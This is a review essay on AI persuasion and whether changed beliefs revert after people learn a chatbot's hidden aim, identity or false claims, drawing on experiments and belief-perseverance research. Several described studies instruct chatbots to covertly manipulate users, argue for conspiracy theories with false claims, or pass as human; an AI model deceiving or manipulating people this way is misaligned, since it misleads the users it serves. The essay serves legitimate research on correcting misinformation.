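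The table also shows that after the debriefing, when both groups knew the chatbot's aim, people who had seen notices during the chat still thought less of the advice than those who had not. The debriefing closed more than half of the gap between the groups on whether the advice was biased. It closed only about a fifth of the gap in their plans to act, and even that change could be due to chance.

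Part of the reason may be that the notices gave people more detail. They highlighted particular phrases, named the tactic in each and explained how it might influence the reader, whereas the debriefing described the aim in general terms. The chatbot was also instructed to back off when someone resisted, so people who resisted after a notice may have received different advice. The comparison shows that the late reveal did not have the same effect as the notices, but timing may not be the main cause of the difference.

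#### Trust in AI assistants generally

Smith and colleagues also asked participants about AI assistants in general, once at the start of the study and once after the partial debriefing. Among people who had seen no notices, agreement that assistants are honest about what they are trying to do fell from 5.03 to 4.52 on the seven-point scale. Willingness to act on an assistant's advice without double-checking fell from 3.29 to 2.99, and agreement that assistants give useful, competent advice fell from 5.26 to 5.04. Agreement that they have their users' best interests in mind barely changed.

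The group that saw notices lost trust on all four questions. The groups differed most clearly on the question about users' best interests, where agreement fell from 4.61 to 4.18 among people who saw notices. Perhaps repeated reminders of one chatbot's hidden motives made these people wonder about the motives of other chatbots, while people told only once, at the end, could treat that chatbot as an exception.

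The first of these ratings came before the conversation, so the fall could be due to the conversation, the reveal or both. The researchers attribute it to exposure to a manipulative chatbot. For people who saw no notices, the reveal probably contributed a good deal, since just before it they still tended to agree that the chatbot had good intentions (an average of 5.02 out of 7). Another group that talked to the same chatbot but answered the general questions before the debriefing would have shown how much was due to each. The study still gives a fair indication that people extend some of their distrust to other assistants, mostly on honesty and much less on competence.

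#### Looking back at the conversation

Before the main experiment, Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people about an earlier version of the notices. Each person chatted with a manipulative chatbot, and the first warning appeared after its third reply. Afterwards, an interviewer asked the participant what the chatbot had been trying to achieve, then went back through the transcript with them. One question was whether a message from before the first warning now read differently.

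Ines has to do something similar when she thinks back to the stranger's messages, though she may not have a transcript. The interviews were meant to improve the interface, and the published findings are more about its design than about how people reinterpreted particular messages. But they do show that a reveal can confirm a suspicion people already had. One participant had "the feeling that it was trying to push me" without knowing how, and the labels gave the participant a name for that feeling. Others had recognised the chatbot's intent unaided and saw little point in opening the explanations, so the researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main study.

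The same difference appeared after the debriefing in the main experiment. People who had seen notices more often wrote that the debriefing confirmed their suspicions, while those who had not more often described it as new. Yet the two groups reported similar amounts of opinion change. A reveal may therefore have little effect on a belief either because the belief is resistant to change or because the person had already taken the chatbot's motives into account during the conversation. Asking people what they suspect just before the reveal would help separate these cases.

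#### A larger study that stopped one question short

Smith and colleagues based their chatbot on one from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026). In that earlier study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for everyday advice, knowing it was an AI. Some got a neutral assistant, and others got one with a hidden aim, either harmful (such as making the user dependent on the chatbot) or benign (such as encouraging healthy ways of coping). Beliefs moved an average of 15.7 points on a 100-point scale, counting movement in either direction.

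At the end, the researchers revealed the hidden aim and asked participants how far they agreed that the aim was morally wrong. They did not measure the belief again. A participant could think it wrong to push lonely people towards dependence on a chatbot and still believe that AI can provide emotional support, one of the statements participants had rated.

The omission is especially unfortunate because some of the hidden aims were benign. Outside experiments, people usually discover a hidden purpose and its harmfulness together. With one more belief rating, Shen and colleagues could have compared people who learned that a chatbot had secretly tried to help them with people who learned that it had secretly tried to exploit them. If both groups' beliefs had returned equally towards the baseline, the secrecy itself would have been the likely reason. A larger return after a harmful aim would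 have suggested that people also take the aim into account.

### When the news arrives between conversations

Wei and colleagues asked their 24 participants about the chatbot and about their own opinions in every conversation, so the study might seem to show whether a reveal changes people's views of the chatbot more than their own opinions. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset with sensors while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they had chosen themselves. In half the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. In the other half, it received neither.

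On a seven-point scale, participants gave the chatbot average persuasiveness ratings of 2.8 and 3.2 in the first two conversations, after adjustment for sensing. The ratings dropped to 2.0 and 2.1 after participants learned about the sensors. Their attitudes moved towards the chatbot's side by about the same amount before and after they learned this.

But the experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size, which sounds like a warning about the next two conversations rather than the kind of late reveal that matters to Ines. Each conversation was about a new topic, and participants did not go back to rate their opinions on the first two. The study therefore compares persuasion before and after a warning, and did not measure whether changed opinions returned to their baseline.

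Tiredness could explain the lower ratings, but the timing makes this somewhat less likely, because ratings had been rising slightly and then fell at once by about 1.6 points. Participants' negative mood, by contrast, declined gradually over the session, as one would expect if they were getting used to the situation. The drop still does not establish that the announcement lowered the ratings, because the later topics were different and everyone heard the announcement, which left no comparison group.

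The steady attitudes are also weak evidence that the announcement had no effect. In 44 of the 93 analysable conversations, attitudes did not change at all. The estimated effect of sensing on attitude change was uncertain by about half a scale point either way. If the estimate for the announcement was about as uncertain, the announcement could have noticeably weakened the chatbot's influence without the researchers detecting it.

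The interviews suggest two reasons why people's persuasiveness ratings might change when their attitudes don't. One participant found the chatbot's points valid but had too strong an opinion to change it. Such people give a high rating because they think the argument is good, and if they lower it later, they have no changed belief to reverse. Another participant knew about the sensors but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". People can know that a chatbot has a hidden advantage without knowing which of its arguments to discount. The shoppers who learned only which books had a sponsor, and the advice-seekers who learned only the chatbot's aim, had the same problem.

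### Learning only that the persuader was a machine

Everyone in these studies knew from the start that they were dealing with an AI or a search page, unlike Ines, who believed that a fellow commuter had changed her mind. No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of learning the persuader's identity afterwards. In such an experiment, people would be persuaded by an AI they took for a human, learn only that it was an AI, and then rate their belief again. Their ratings would be compared with those of a group that had not yet been told.

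The sales calls that Luo, Tong and colleagues studied in 2019 come closest. Disclosing the bot late reduced sales less than disclosing it beforehand, but this is little evidence about reversion. Customers who learned about the bot after the pitch but before deciding had not yet committed. If one of them was leaning towards yes and then said no, the records show only a lost sale, not the change of mind. For customers who learned after buying, the sale had already gone through, so a test of reversion would need to compare how many of them cancelled with how many cancelled among buyers who did not learn about the bot.

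A donation experiment could avoid this problem. People could pledge part of their payment to a charity after talking to a chatbot they took for a human volunteer, learn that it was a chatbot, and then confirm or withdraw the pledge. Comparing them with donors who confirmed before learning the truth would show how many pledges depended on the belief that a person had asked. The experiment would still measure a choice rather than a belief, and someone who withdraws a pledge out of irritation may think as highly of the charity as before.

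The other studies described earlier do not show whether changed beliefs last after disclosure. In those that presented AI partners as human, participants last rated their beliefs before learning the truth. The study of AI authorship repeated its questions after the disclosure, but these were about the text, and readers might rate an essay lower while still agreeing with it.

It would be difficult to isolate the effect of learning that a persuader was an AI. People will believe that a chatbot is human only if somebody tells them so or lets them assume it, so the reveal also exposes a deception. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing a chatbot that claims to be a person with one that never says what it is. Both reveals might surprise people, but only the first chatbot would have lied to them directly. Until someone makes this comparison, the best guide to the effect of identity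 is the research on labels shown beforehand, which mostly points to a small effect and has the limitations already described.

### Do opinions of the persuader move more than the belief?

These studies suggest that people readily think less of a persuader when they learn its purpose, but mostly stick with a choice they have already made. Dividing each change by the standard deviation of people's first answers puts the results on a rough common scale. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, participants who saw no notices rated the advice about 0.6 standard deviations less accurate after learning the purpose, and their plans to act on it fell by about 0.3. In the experiments by Salvi and colleagues, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 0.1 standard deviations after persuasion.

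The difference between 0.6 and 0.3 is more useful because the same people answered both questions after the same reveal. The 0.1 comes from another experiment with a different chatbot, a different debriefing and a yes-or-no choice, so it could be lower for many reasons. Salvi and colleagues asked shoppers how satisfied they were with the chatbot only before the debriefing, so we can't compare the small fall in kept books with any change in the chatbot's reputation. After the reveal, neither group both rated the persuader and repeated the original measure of persuasion. The pattern therefore rests on comparing one group's opinions with another group's choices.

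Two features of the measurements probably exaggerate it. One is that the first ratings to fall were about exactly what the reveal disclosed. When researchers announce that a chatbot was steering people towards one conclusion, agreeing that its advice was biased is close to repeating the announcement. The announcement bears only indirectly on whether overwork leads to better outcomes, or whether a novel is worth reading. The other is that participants had an obvious polite answer when they rated the advice, and giving it had no consequences for them, whereas the shoppers' second answer determined what they would get.

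There are still reasons to take the pattern seriously. Most shoppers who had at first chosen their book over a dollar chose it again after the debriefing, although a modest loss of appeal should have been enough to change their minds. In the long-running experiment by Velez and colleagues, willingness to recommend the assistant also fell more than political attitudes moved, though that experiment had no reveal. Costello and colleagues did reverse a belief completely, but their debriefing corrected the false claims as well as exposing the persuader.

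The evidence shows that people can come to think less of a persuader without returning to their old belief. It doesn't show how much of the changed belief usually remains, because none of these studies lets us calculate how much of the change is reversed when people learn only who persuaded them or why. Smith and colleagues could have measured this by showing the 0-to-100 scale once more, to half of the participants after the partial debriefing and to the other half before it.

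## When people are told afterwards that the claims were false

Learning that a persuader's claims were false removes a reason for the belief itself, so one would expect it to reverse more of the change than learning the persuader's identity or purpose. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (later retitled *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured a belief before the persuasion, after it, and again after a debriefing that included a rebuttal of the AI's false claims. After the debriefing, belief was lower than at the start.

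### From the first conversation to the third rating

The four studies had 3,996 participants. In the first three, each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75, which left out committed believers and firm sceptics. Participants then exchanged up to ten messages with GPT-4o, which argued for the theory with a random half and against it with the rest. Afterwards, participants rated the theory again.

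People whose AI had argued for the theory then had a two-part debriefing. They first read a notice that the AI might have given them false or misleading information and that the study was about AI persuasion. The researchers checked that they understood some of the earlier statements were false, and promised them accurate information next.

The second part was a conversation with a fresh copy of the model, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and the first copy's instructions. It had to acknowledge the person's experience without judging them, pick out the false claims, and answer each one in its opening message with verifiable facts and as much detail as possible. It also had to offer tools for critical thinking, a little like the "process debriefing" of the 1970s, in which psychologists explained how a discredited belief can survive. Participants could leave after sending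 one message or send up to ten. Then they rated the theory a third time.

In Study 1, belief rose by about 13 points in the first conversation, then fell by 19.2 points after the debriefing, to 5.8 points below the baseline. Study 2 repeated the procedure with a different version of GPT-4o, and belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the baseline. The rise in the table is calculated from the last two figures. The last column shows results for people whose AI argued against the theory from the start.

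| Study | Rise in first conversation | Fall after debriefing | Final position relative to baseline | Reversal share | Change when the AI argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 13.4 | 19.2 | −5.8 | 1.4 | −12.1 |
| Study 2 | 12.2 | 15.4 | −3.2 | 1.3 | −12.9 |

Both overshoots were larger than chance would explain. An earlier version of the paper reported falls of 17.7 and 14.6 points but the same final positions, so the overshoots are the same whichever estimates are better.

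### Why belief may have ended below the baseline

The last column of the table suggests that the overshoot came from hearing arguments against the theory, rather than from a backlash in which people rejected what the AI had argued for because it had misled them. People who were just as unsure, and whom nobody had deceived, moved about 12 points away from the theory after one conversation with an AI that argued against it. The debriefed participants had a similar conversation. Their second AI had instructions to correct false claims rather than to persuade, but it is difficult to rebut the case for a conspiracy theory in detail without making a case against it.

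On this reading, the second conversation took away the reasons for believing the theory that people had picked up in the first, and gave them new reasons to doubt it. The new reasons alone could lower belief below the baseline, even if people felt no anger.

The comparison also suggests that the first conversation may have kept some of its influence. The debriefed participants in Study 1 ended 5.8 points below the baseline, but people who had heard only the case against the theory ended 12.1 points below. In Study 2 the gap was wider, at 9.7 points. If the two kinds of conversation were equally persuasive, these gaps would be the influence that the false claims kept after they were corrected, an example of the continued influence effect. Some of that influence would then have persisted even when the reversal share was above 1.

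The conversations probably were not equally persuasive, though. The second AI had a different task, participants could end its conversation sooner, and they had already discussed the subject once. Researchers could measure the correction's own effect by giving it to people whose first conversation was about an unrelated topic. If those people ended 12 points below the baseline and the deceived ones only 6 below, the 6-point difference would be a much better measure of the false claims' lasting effect.

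The debriefing may still have caused a backlash against AI, but nobody measured this. In the first three studies, participants rated their trust in AI only before the debriefing. The size of the fall in belief is only weak evidence against a backlash. If much of the fall happened during the second conversation, people were still willing to learn from a copy of the model that had misled them, which would not fit a general revulsion against AI. But the notice alone may have produced most of the fall, and the researchers' vouching for the second AI may have reassured people.

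Study 4 provides better evidence. In it, Costello and colleagues also gave the correction to people whom an AI had argued out of a conspiracy theory, and the change in their beliefs persisted. If people simply turned against the position of an AI they had come to distrust, these participants should have moved back towards the conspiracy theory.

This result is reassuring if the worry is that debriefings will undo accurate persuasion as well as false persuasion, but it doesn't show that a bare notice would be equally harmless. An AI that checks arguments against a conspiracy theory will usually find less to correct than one that checks arguments for it. In Study 1, an automated fact-checker scored about 10 per cent of the claims made against the theories below 40 out of 100, compared with about 20 per cent of the claims made for them. A person who read only that the AI might have misled them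 would not know which kind of conversation they had had.

### What the notice did, and what the rebuttal did

Participants did not rate the theory between the notice and the second conversation, so the 19.2-point fall combines the effects of both. Most of the fall may have come as soon as people learned that some of the statements were false, or only after the second AI explained what was wrong with them. The difference matters in practice because a platform can send a notice to a million users at almost no cost, while a rebuttal requires knowing what each of them heard.

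An extra rating after the notice would help, but people who have just given one answer may stick to it. It would be safer to assign people at random to the notice alone, the rebuttal alone, both or neither. The group that gets neither would also show how much of the fall comes from being asked a third time.

Politeness may also explain some of the fall, since participants had just had to confirm they understood that some of the AI's statements were false.

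All participants also knew throughout that they were talking to an AI, so the result doesn't add to the limited evidence on what happens when people learn this only afterwards. In the debriefing, they learned that the AI had misled them and what it had tried to make them believe.

The timing was also unusually favourable to the correction. Study 1 took participants 26 minutes on average, including both conversations. They had no time to repeat the claims to a friend or form other opinions based on them, as Ines might have done in the week before she learned about the stranger. The researchers report no follow-up, so it is unknown whether belief stayed below the baseline.

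Finally, the third rating covered only the theory that people had discussed. The first conversation had also slightly increased their belief in other conspiracy theories and raised their trust in AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Rebutting claims about the Kennedy assassination, for example, might not reverse those changes.

### Lowering trust in AI compared with correcting the content

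Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, separated information about the source from information about the claims. Their two experiments had 1,223 American participants. All except a control group, which read something harmless, read an article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone in the end. The researchers had produced the article with ChatGPT and edited it. Some readers were told the author was ChatGPT, and others that it was a man called Alex Kennedy. After a one-minute word puzzle, all participants rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory and then their trust in AI-generated information.

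In the first experiment, people read a one-sided article. One group first read a warning that AI systems reproduce human biases and sometimes produce false information. Another group saw ChatGPT's usual disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The warning lowered trust in AI but did not measurably reduce the article's influence on people's reasoning. The disclaimer had no measurable effect on trust or on the article's influence.

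For the second experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT for 20 misleading arguments and used the seven that a separate group of readers found most persuasive. Some of these cited experts and studies that did not exist. The warning was longer this time, and explained that AI tools can invent statistics and attribute them to made-up experts, as the article did. A third group got no warning but read a 77-word correction afterwards. The correction told them that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and the evidence largely incorrect, and gave some criticisms of the theory. A fourth group got both the warning and the correction.

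The next table shows how much of the article's influence each message removed, compared with people who saw ChatGPT named as the author and got no message. A figure of 0 means the message made no difference, and 1 means people agreed with the theory no more than the control group did. The figures are calculated from the published test statistics. This works because the groups were about equal in size, so the square root of each statistic is proportional to the difference between two averages.

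| Message | When people saw it | Share of the article's influence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer (first experiment) | After | 0.10 |
| Warning about AI (first experiment) | Before | 0.11 |
| Longer warning about AI (second experiment) | Before | 0.30 |
| Correction of the content (second experiment) | After | 0.43 |
| Longer warning and correction (second experiment) | Before and after | 0.76 |

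Only the last two effects were statistically significant. The figures for the disclaimer and the correction are estimates of how much of the persuasion was reversed, using the control group in place of a baseline, whereas a warning beforehand can only prevent persuasion. These estimates are imprecise, and for the correction the data are consistent with anything from about a tenth to three quarters.

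The correction had a detectable effect and the warning about the source did not, but the difference between them could easily be chance. These results therefore don't clearly show that correcting the content works better than discrediting the source. The second experiment does show that the two together worked better than either alone. Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the article's influence, but the evidence for that is weaker. About a quarter of the influence remained, by the study's estimate, and the group was too small to distinguish a remainder of that size from zero.

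People could trust AI less and still reason with what it had told them. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the participants did not know enough about economics to find the flaws. A reader may accept that AI tools invent studies and still not know whether a particular study of tax incentives exists. With more familiar subjects, suspicion might be enough to make people look for counter-arguments. This could be why Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) had more success when they discredited sources after the message in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, which used fictional everyday events.

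The 77-word correction reversed a much smaller share of the belief change than the debriefing about conspiracy theories did (0.43, against 1.4 and 1.3), probably because it was less detailed. Participants in the economics experiment learned that the evidence was largely incorrect, but the correction did not go through the seven arguments. In the conspiracy studies, the second AI had the transcript and responded to what each person had heard. The studies also differed in subject and in whether people read an article or had a conversation, so the comparison cannot show how much the detail contributed.

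### What a debriefing has to contain

A debriefing has to state plainly that particular claims were false. The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" applies to everything ChatGPT writes, so it gives readers no reason to doubt any particular text. People are also poor at working out on their own that an AI has been misleading them, as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for one of two answers.

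When participants never learned the right answers, an AI that had always been wrong still persuaded them in 48 per cent of cases, about as often as one that had always been right. When they saw the right answer after each conversation, they followed the unreliable AI only 21 per cent of the time and the reliable one 67 per cent. These figures concern advice on new questions, so they show how learning that claims were false changes the AI's future influence, not whether beliefs it has already changed revert. They do suggest that people who aren't told the claims were false have little reason to reconsider them.

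The debriefing should answer the false claims one by one and replace them with accurate information. If the forum's moderators tell Ines only that the stranger's traffic figures were invented, she may still vaguely remember that traffic fell in other cities. If they also give her the real figures, she can reason from those instead. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told an AI to argue without evidence, and it lost most of its effect. A correction without evidence may be weak for the same reason.

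Telling people which claims were false will not be enough to undo the change in belief when the persuader mostly told the truth. In Study 1 of the conspiracy experiments, about four fifths of the claims in favour of the theories scored at least 40 out of 100 for accuracy. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 13.4 points. In Study 3, the AI was instructed to use only accurate arguments. Its influence fell sharply, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory, but belief still rose by 4.8 points.

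Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Suppose the stranger correctly told Ines about three cities where traffic fell after a charge, but left out two where it soon returned. The moderators would have nothing to retract, and could only undo the false impression by telling her about the missing cities. To do that, they need to know what the persuader was trying to achieve as well as what it said. The second AI in the conspiracy studies could read the first one's instructions, which fact-checkers outside a laboratory usually can't do.

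Including some information about the persuader also seems worthwhile, since the combination did best in the economics experiment. That evidence is indirect, because the warning there came before the article and described AI in general. Ecker and colleagues provide more direct support from human and media sources. A message had less influence when people were told afterwards that its source had a conflict of interest, and discrediting the source was particularly effective when combined with a correction of the content.

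The source of a correction may affect the persuader's reputation more than it affects the belief. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false claim about health, for instance that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants got a correction from a web page, from Drew itself or from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry. On a seven-point scale, belief in the claim fell by 2.6 points after the web page's correction, 2.8 after Drew's and 3.0 after Dr. Kerry's. These differences were small enough to be chance, though with groups of this size the researchers could have missed a difference of more than half a point. They did not measure belief before Drew made the claim, so we can't calculate how much of Drew's effect the corrections reversed.

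Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself and at 4.8 when someone else corrected it. Sen and Lee conclude that outside corrections damage a chatbot's credibility and self-correction does not. But they measured trust only at the end, so self-correction may instead have raised trust in Drew above its level before the error. Drew's claim also looked like an honest mistake, and people might be less forgiving of a chatbot that admitted it had followed instructions to mislead them.

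Anyone who writes a debriefing also has to decide where the belief should end up. Few people would object if belief in a baseless conspiracy theory fell below its baseline, but reasonable people disagree about a charge for driving into the city, and the moderators should not turn Ines against it. The correction in the economics experiment shows how easily this can happen, since it criticised trickle-down economics without mentioning any argument in its favour. The moderators could test their text on forum members who never met the stranger. If support for the charge fell among them too, the text itself would be turning people against it.

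## Why beliefs outlive the evidence for them

The debriefing in the conspiracy experiments lowered belief below its baseline, but it included a second conversation that presented counter-evidence. When people learn only that their evidence was worthless, part of the belief usually survives. Psychologists who study belief perseverance test whether people keep an opinion after learning that somebody invented the information behind it. Those who study the continued influence effect test whether people still use a retracted claim when they reason about an event, even though they remember the retraction.

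### Invented scores and invented firefighters

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked 204 female students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. The researchers gave them invented good or bad scores and later told some of them that the scores were random, which they understood and accepted. Among these students, those given good scores still rated their ability higher and expected to do better in future than those given bad scores.

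In the second experiment, other students watched and overheard everything, including the debriefing, and they also kept their impression of the person's ability. Pride or hurt feelings can't easily explain that, because the observers had received no score.

Two of the researchers then worked with Craig Anderson to test whether beliefs about the world survive in the same way. In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980), they gave Stanford students descriptions of a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, with each firefighter's answers to five choices between a risky and a cautious option. Some students read that the successful firefighter took more risks, and others read that he was more cautious. The students wrote a page explaining the connection between risk-taking and success. Two thirds of them then learned that the researchers had made up the evidence,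 had given other students the opposite version, and did not know the truth themselves.

Afterwards the students estimated how often good and bad firefighters choose the risky option. Without a debriefing, students who had read the pro-risk version thought good firefighters would choose it 51.8 percentage points more often than bad ones, while students who had read the pro-caution version thought good firefighters would choose it 14.2 points less often. With a debriefing, the pro-risk group still thought 36.0 points more often and the pro-caution group 1.3 points less often. The gap between the two groups was therefore 66 points without a debriefing and 37 points with one. It would have been zero if the students had fully returned to the baseline.

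Anderson and colleagues wrote that the beliefs had survived "virtually intact", because the reduction was not statistically significant. But each undebriefed group had only ten students, too few to detect a moderate effect. Debriefing clearly weakened the beliefs in a second experiment, in which only half of the debriefed students first wrote an explanation. The table shows the share of the gap between the two versions that the debriefing removed, calculated from the published averages. This share resembles a reversal share, except that it compares groups who read opposite evidence rather than people with their own baseline.

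| What students judged | First experiment, explanation written | Second experiment, explanation written | Second experiment, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often good and bad firefighters take risks | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| How well four new trainees would do | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| How firefighters would answer new dilemmas | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

Each group had ten or twenty students, so the individual figures are rough. But the debriefing weakened the belief less in students who had explained it, and the difference was significant when the researchers combined the three measures.

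### Reasons that the debriefing does not mention

Anderson and colleagues think the beliefs survived because people had thought of reasons for them. Students who had read the pro-risk version often described a brave firefighter who saves people from a burning building while a timid colleague stands by. Students who had read the pro-caution version described a cautious firefighter who weighs the danger before acting while a reckless colleague endangers everyone. Either story is plausible without the two invented cases, so the students still had a reason for their belief after the researchers withdrew the cases.

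The written explanations support this. In the first experiment, students who gave a general reason why risk-taking or caution should help kept more of the belief after the debriefing than those who merely restated what the two firefighters had chosen. The second experiment showed a pattern in the same direction, but it could have been chance. In a follow-up with the same materials, *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, students wrote explanations for both theories at the end, and the arguments that came to them most readily matched the belief they had kept.

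The students could describe the debriefing accurately but thought it irrelevant, because the relationship they had read about seemed to be the true one. Although the researchers had just convinced other students that risk-taking was bad for firefighters, one student in the pro-risk group warned them that the experiment would fail because nobody could be convinced of that.

The second experiment, however, had no group that wrote an explanation but was not debriefed. Writing an explanation may have strengthened the belief before the debriefing, in which case the debriefing weakened it more in those students than the table suggests. The experiment shows that people who explain a belief hold it more strongly after a debriefing, but not whether explaining made the belief harder to reverse or only stronger to begin with.

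### What process debriefing adds

Ross and colleagues used the term "outcome debriefing" for an ordinary debriefing, which tells people that their scores were invented. They also tried a process debriefing, which explains how an impression can outlast the evidence for it. They reported that the process debriefing was generally enough to eliminate people's mistaken views of themselves.

Warning participants that people search their memories to explain a false result probably helps because it draws attention to thoughts that the outcome debriefing doesn't address. A student who hears that her low score was random may still remember that she has always been bad at reading people, which she recalled to explain the score. If the researchers warn her that people do this, she can ask herself whether she would have thought of it after a high score.

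Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, tested a newer, related method. They measured the opinions of 251 people four times, starting before the misinformation, and compared three ways of returning opinions to their baseline after a retraction. Awareness training taught people about belief perseverance. Counter-explanation asked them to imagine evidence for an alternative claim and explain why it might be true. Counter-speech gave them a ready-made opposing case.

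Counter-speech had a very large effect, and the other two had medium effects. So explaining the bias helps, but supplying the opposing content seems to help more. Awareness training, however, doesn't require knowing what each person heard, and it is less likely to push people towards the opposite view.

### Two explanations of continued influence

The best-known experiment on the continued influence effect, which the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, used a fictional news report about a warehouse fire. The report blamed carelessly stored flammable materials and later retracted this claim. In experiments of this type, people who have read the retraction often still mention the materials when asked why the fire spread so quickly.

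According to the model-updating account, readers build a mental model of the event in which the flammable materials explain the fire. Removing the materials leaves the fire without a cause. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) write that people find such a gap uncomfortable, so they may prefer a complete but wrong model to a correct but incomplete one. Two findings fit this account. A retraction works better if it supplies another cause, such as arson. And in an experiment by Johnson and Seifert, people kept using discredited information when it helped explain what had happened, but not when the report mentioned it only in passing.

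According to the retrieval-failure account, people store both the claim and the retraction in memory. The claim comes to mind automatically, but remembering the retraction takes effort that people sometimes do not make. This would explain why familiar claims are harder to retract.

Forgetting cannot be the whole explanation. In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) had people read mock social media posts that accused fictional politicians of misconduct, then posts that refuted the accusations. People rated these politicians about half a standard deviation lower than politicians who had not been accused. Half an hour later, the difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation. When the researchers counted only politicians whose posts people later recognised correctly, including the refutation,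 a difference of 0.30 to 0.41 remained. But recognising a refutation in a memory test is easier than recalling it unprompted while rating a politician, so the result does not rule out retrieval failure altogether.

Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested the two accounts against each other. Their 435 participants read a claim that a drug company had poisoned a river, then a retraction. Each statement came from a named person, described as either a reliable journalist or a blogger with a record of misleading readers. Some participants saw the description just before the statement, while others saw it only after reading the statement and answering nine questions about how they understood the situation. Forty-five minutes later, all participants rated how much they agreed with the original claim.

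If the effect arises when people search their memories, a late description of the source should still matter, because people know it when they give the final rating. If the effect arises when they build the model, a late description should have no effect. The descriptions made a clear difference when people saw them first and no measurable difference when they saw them afterwards, which favours the model-updating account. People who had not yet seen a description relied on the accusation about as much as those who knew that a reliable journalist had made it. Ines may have trusted her stranger in the same way.

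The test's design made it hard for late information to have an effect. Answering nine questions probably fixed people's understanding of the story, the researchers chose the delay so that any brief effect of the descriptions would wear off, and nobody asked participants to reconsider. When people saw the descriptions early, the credibility of the person retracting the claim also had some influence that the measured mental models did not explain. The model-updating account therefore explains a good deal, but probably not everything.

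### How much usually remains

*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined experiments with a total of 6,878 participants. Misinformation shifted people's answers by 2.4 to 3.1 standard deviations, corrections moved them back by 1.1 to 1.3, and 0.8 to 1.1 remained. Corrections therefore reversed roughly 40% to 75% of the shift, depending on which of these figures are used in the calculation. More of the misinformation's influence remained when people had come up with reasons to support it, as one would expect from the firefighter experiments.

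*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) reports a much lower estimate. Across 32 studies with 6,527 participants, the influence that remained after a correction corresponded to a correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and was only just statistically significant. Both teams found that misinformation still has some influence after a correction, but their estimates differ by a factor of at least seven, presumably because they included different studies and calculated the remaining influence differently.

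Researchers also dispute whether corrections work at all on scientific subjects. Chan and Albarracín's analysis of 75 studies found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) rejected that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied that they had combined studies of several kinds of correction, including research on belief perseverance and continued influence. Because the averages are so unstable, knowing when corrections work better or worse is more useful than any single number.

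Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well if the misinformation came from a credible source, if people had seen it several times, or if time had passed before the correction. All three could apply to Ines. The stranger seemed to be a well-informed commuter, repeated the same figures throughout an evening, and was exposed as an AI only after a week.

### Who delivers the retraction

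A retraction is a claim, and people may not believe it. Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, varied who made the retraction. For example, a denial that a mine had polluted a river could come from a biologist at the water department or an employee of the mine. In the first experiment, 53 Australian students read six news stories and answered questions that measured how much they still relied on the retracted claim. In the second, 68 students read four of the stories and also rated how credible each message was as they read it. Reliance scores run from 0 to 10.

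| What people read | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Story without the claim | not tested | 3.13 |
| Claim, no retraction | 5.31 | 4.93 |
| Retraction by an untrustworthy non-expert | 5.04 | not tested |
| Retraction by an untrustworthy expert | 5.19 | 5.88 |
| Retraction by a trustworthy non-expert | 4.37 | not tested |
| Retraction by a trustworthy expert | 4.33 | not tested |
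| Retraction by the most trustworthy expert available | 4.55 | 5.24 |

In the first experiment, retractions from people the students did not trust had no effect. Retractions from trusted people lowered the score by about a point, and expertise made no difference. This agrees with earlier work by Guillory and Geraci, in which a retraction cleared a politician of taking a bribe. In another of their studies, readers who suspected that the retraction was a cover-up relied more on the original claim.

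In the second experiment, no retraction worked, regardless of its source. Ecker and Antonio suspect that rating every message made the students sceptical. The retractions were also brief denials without supporting arguments. *Vaccination against misinformation* reports another experiment in which trustworthy sources also did no better than expert ones. It is therefore plausible, but not firmly established, that trust is important.

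Distrust of the retraction doesn't fully explain why people keep relying on a retracted claim, either. In the second experiment, 23 students gave the trustworthy retraction the highest possible credibility rating, but they still relied on the claim more than students who had never read it (an average of 4.83 versus 3.13).

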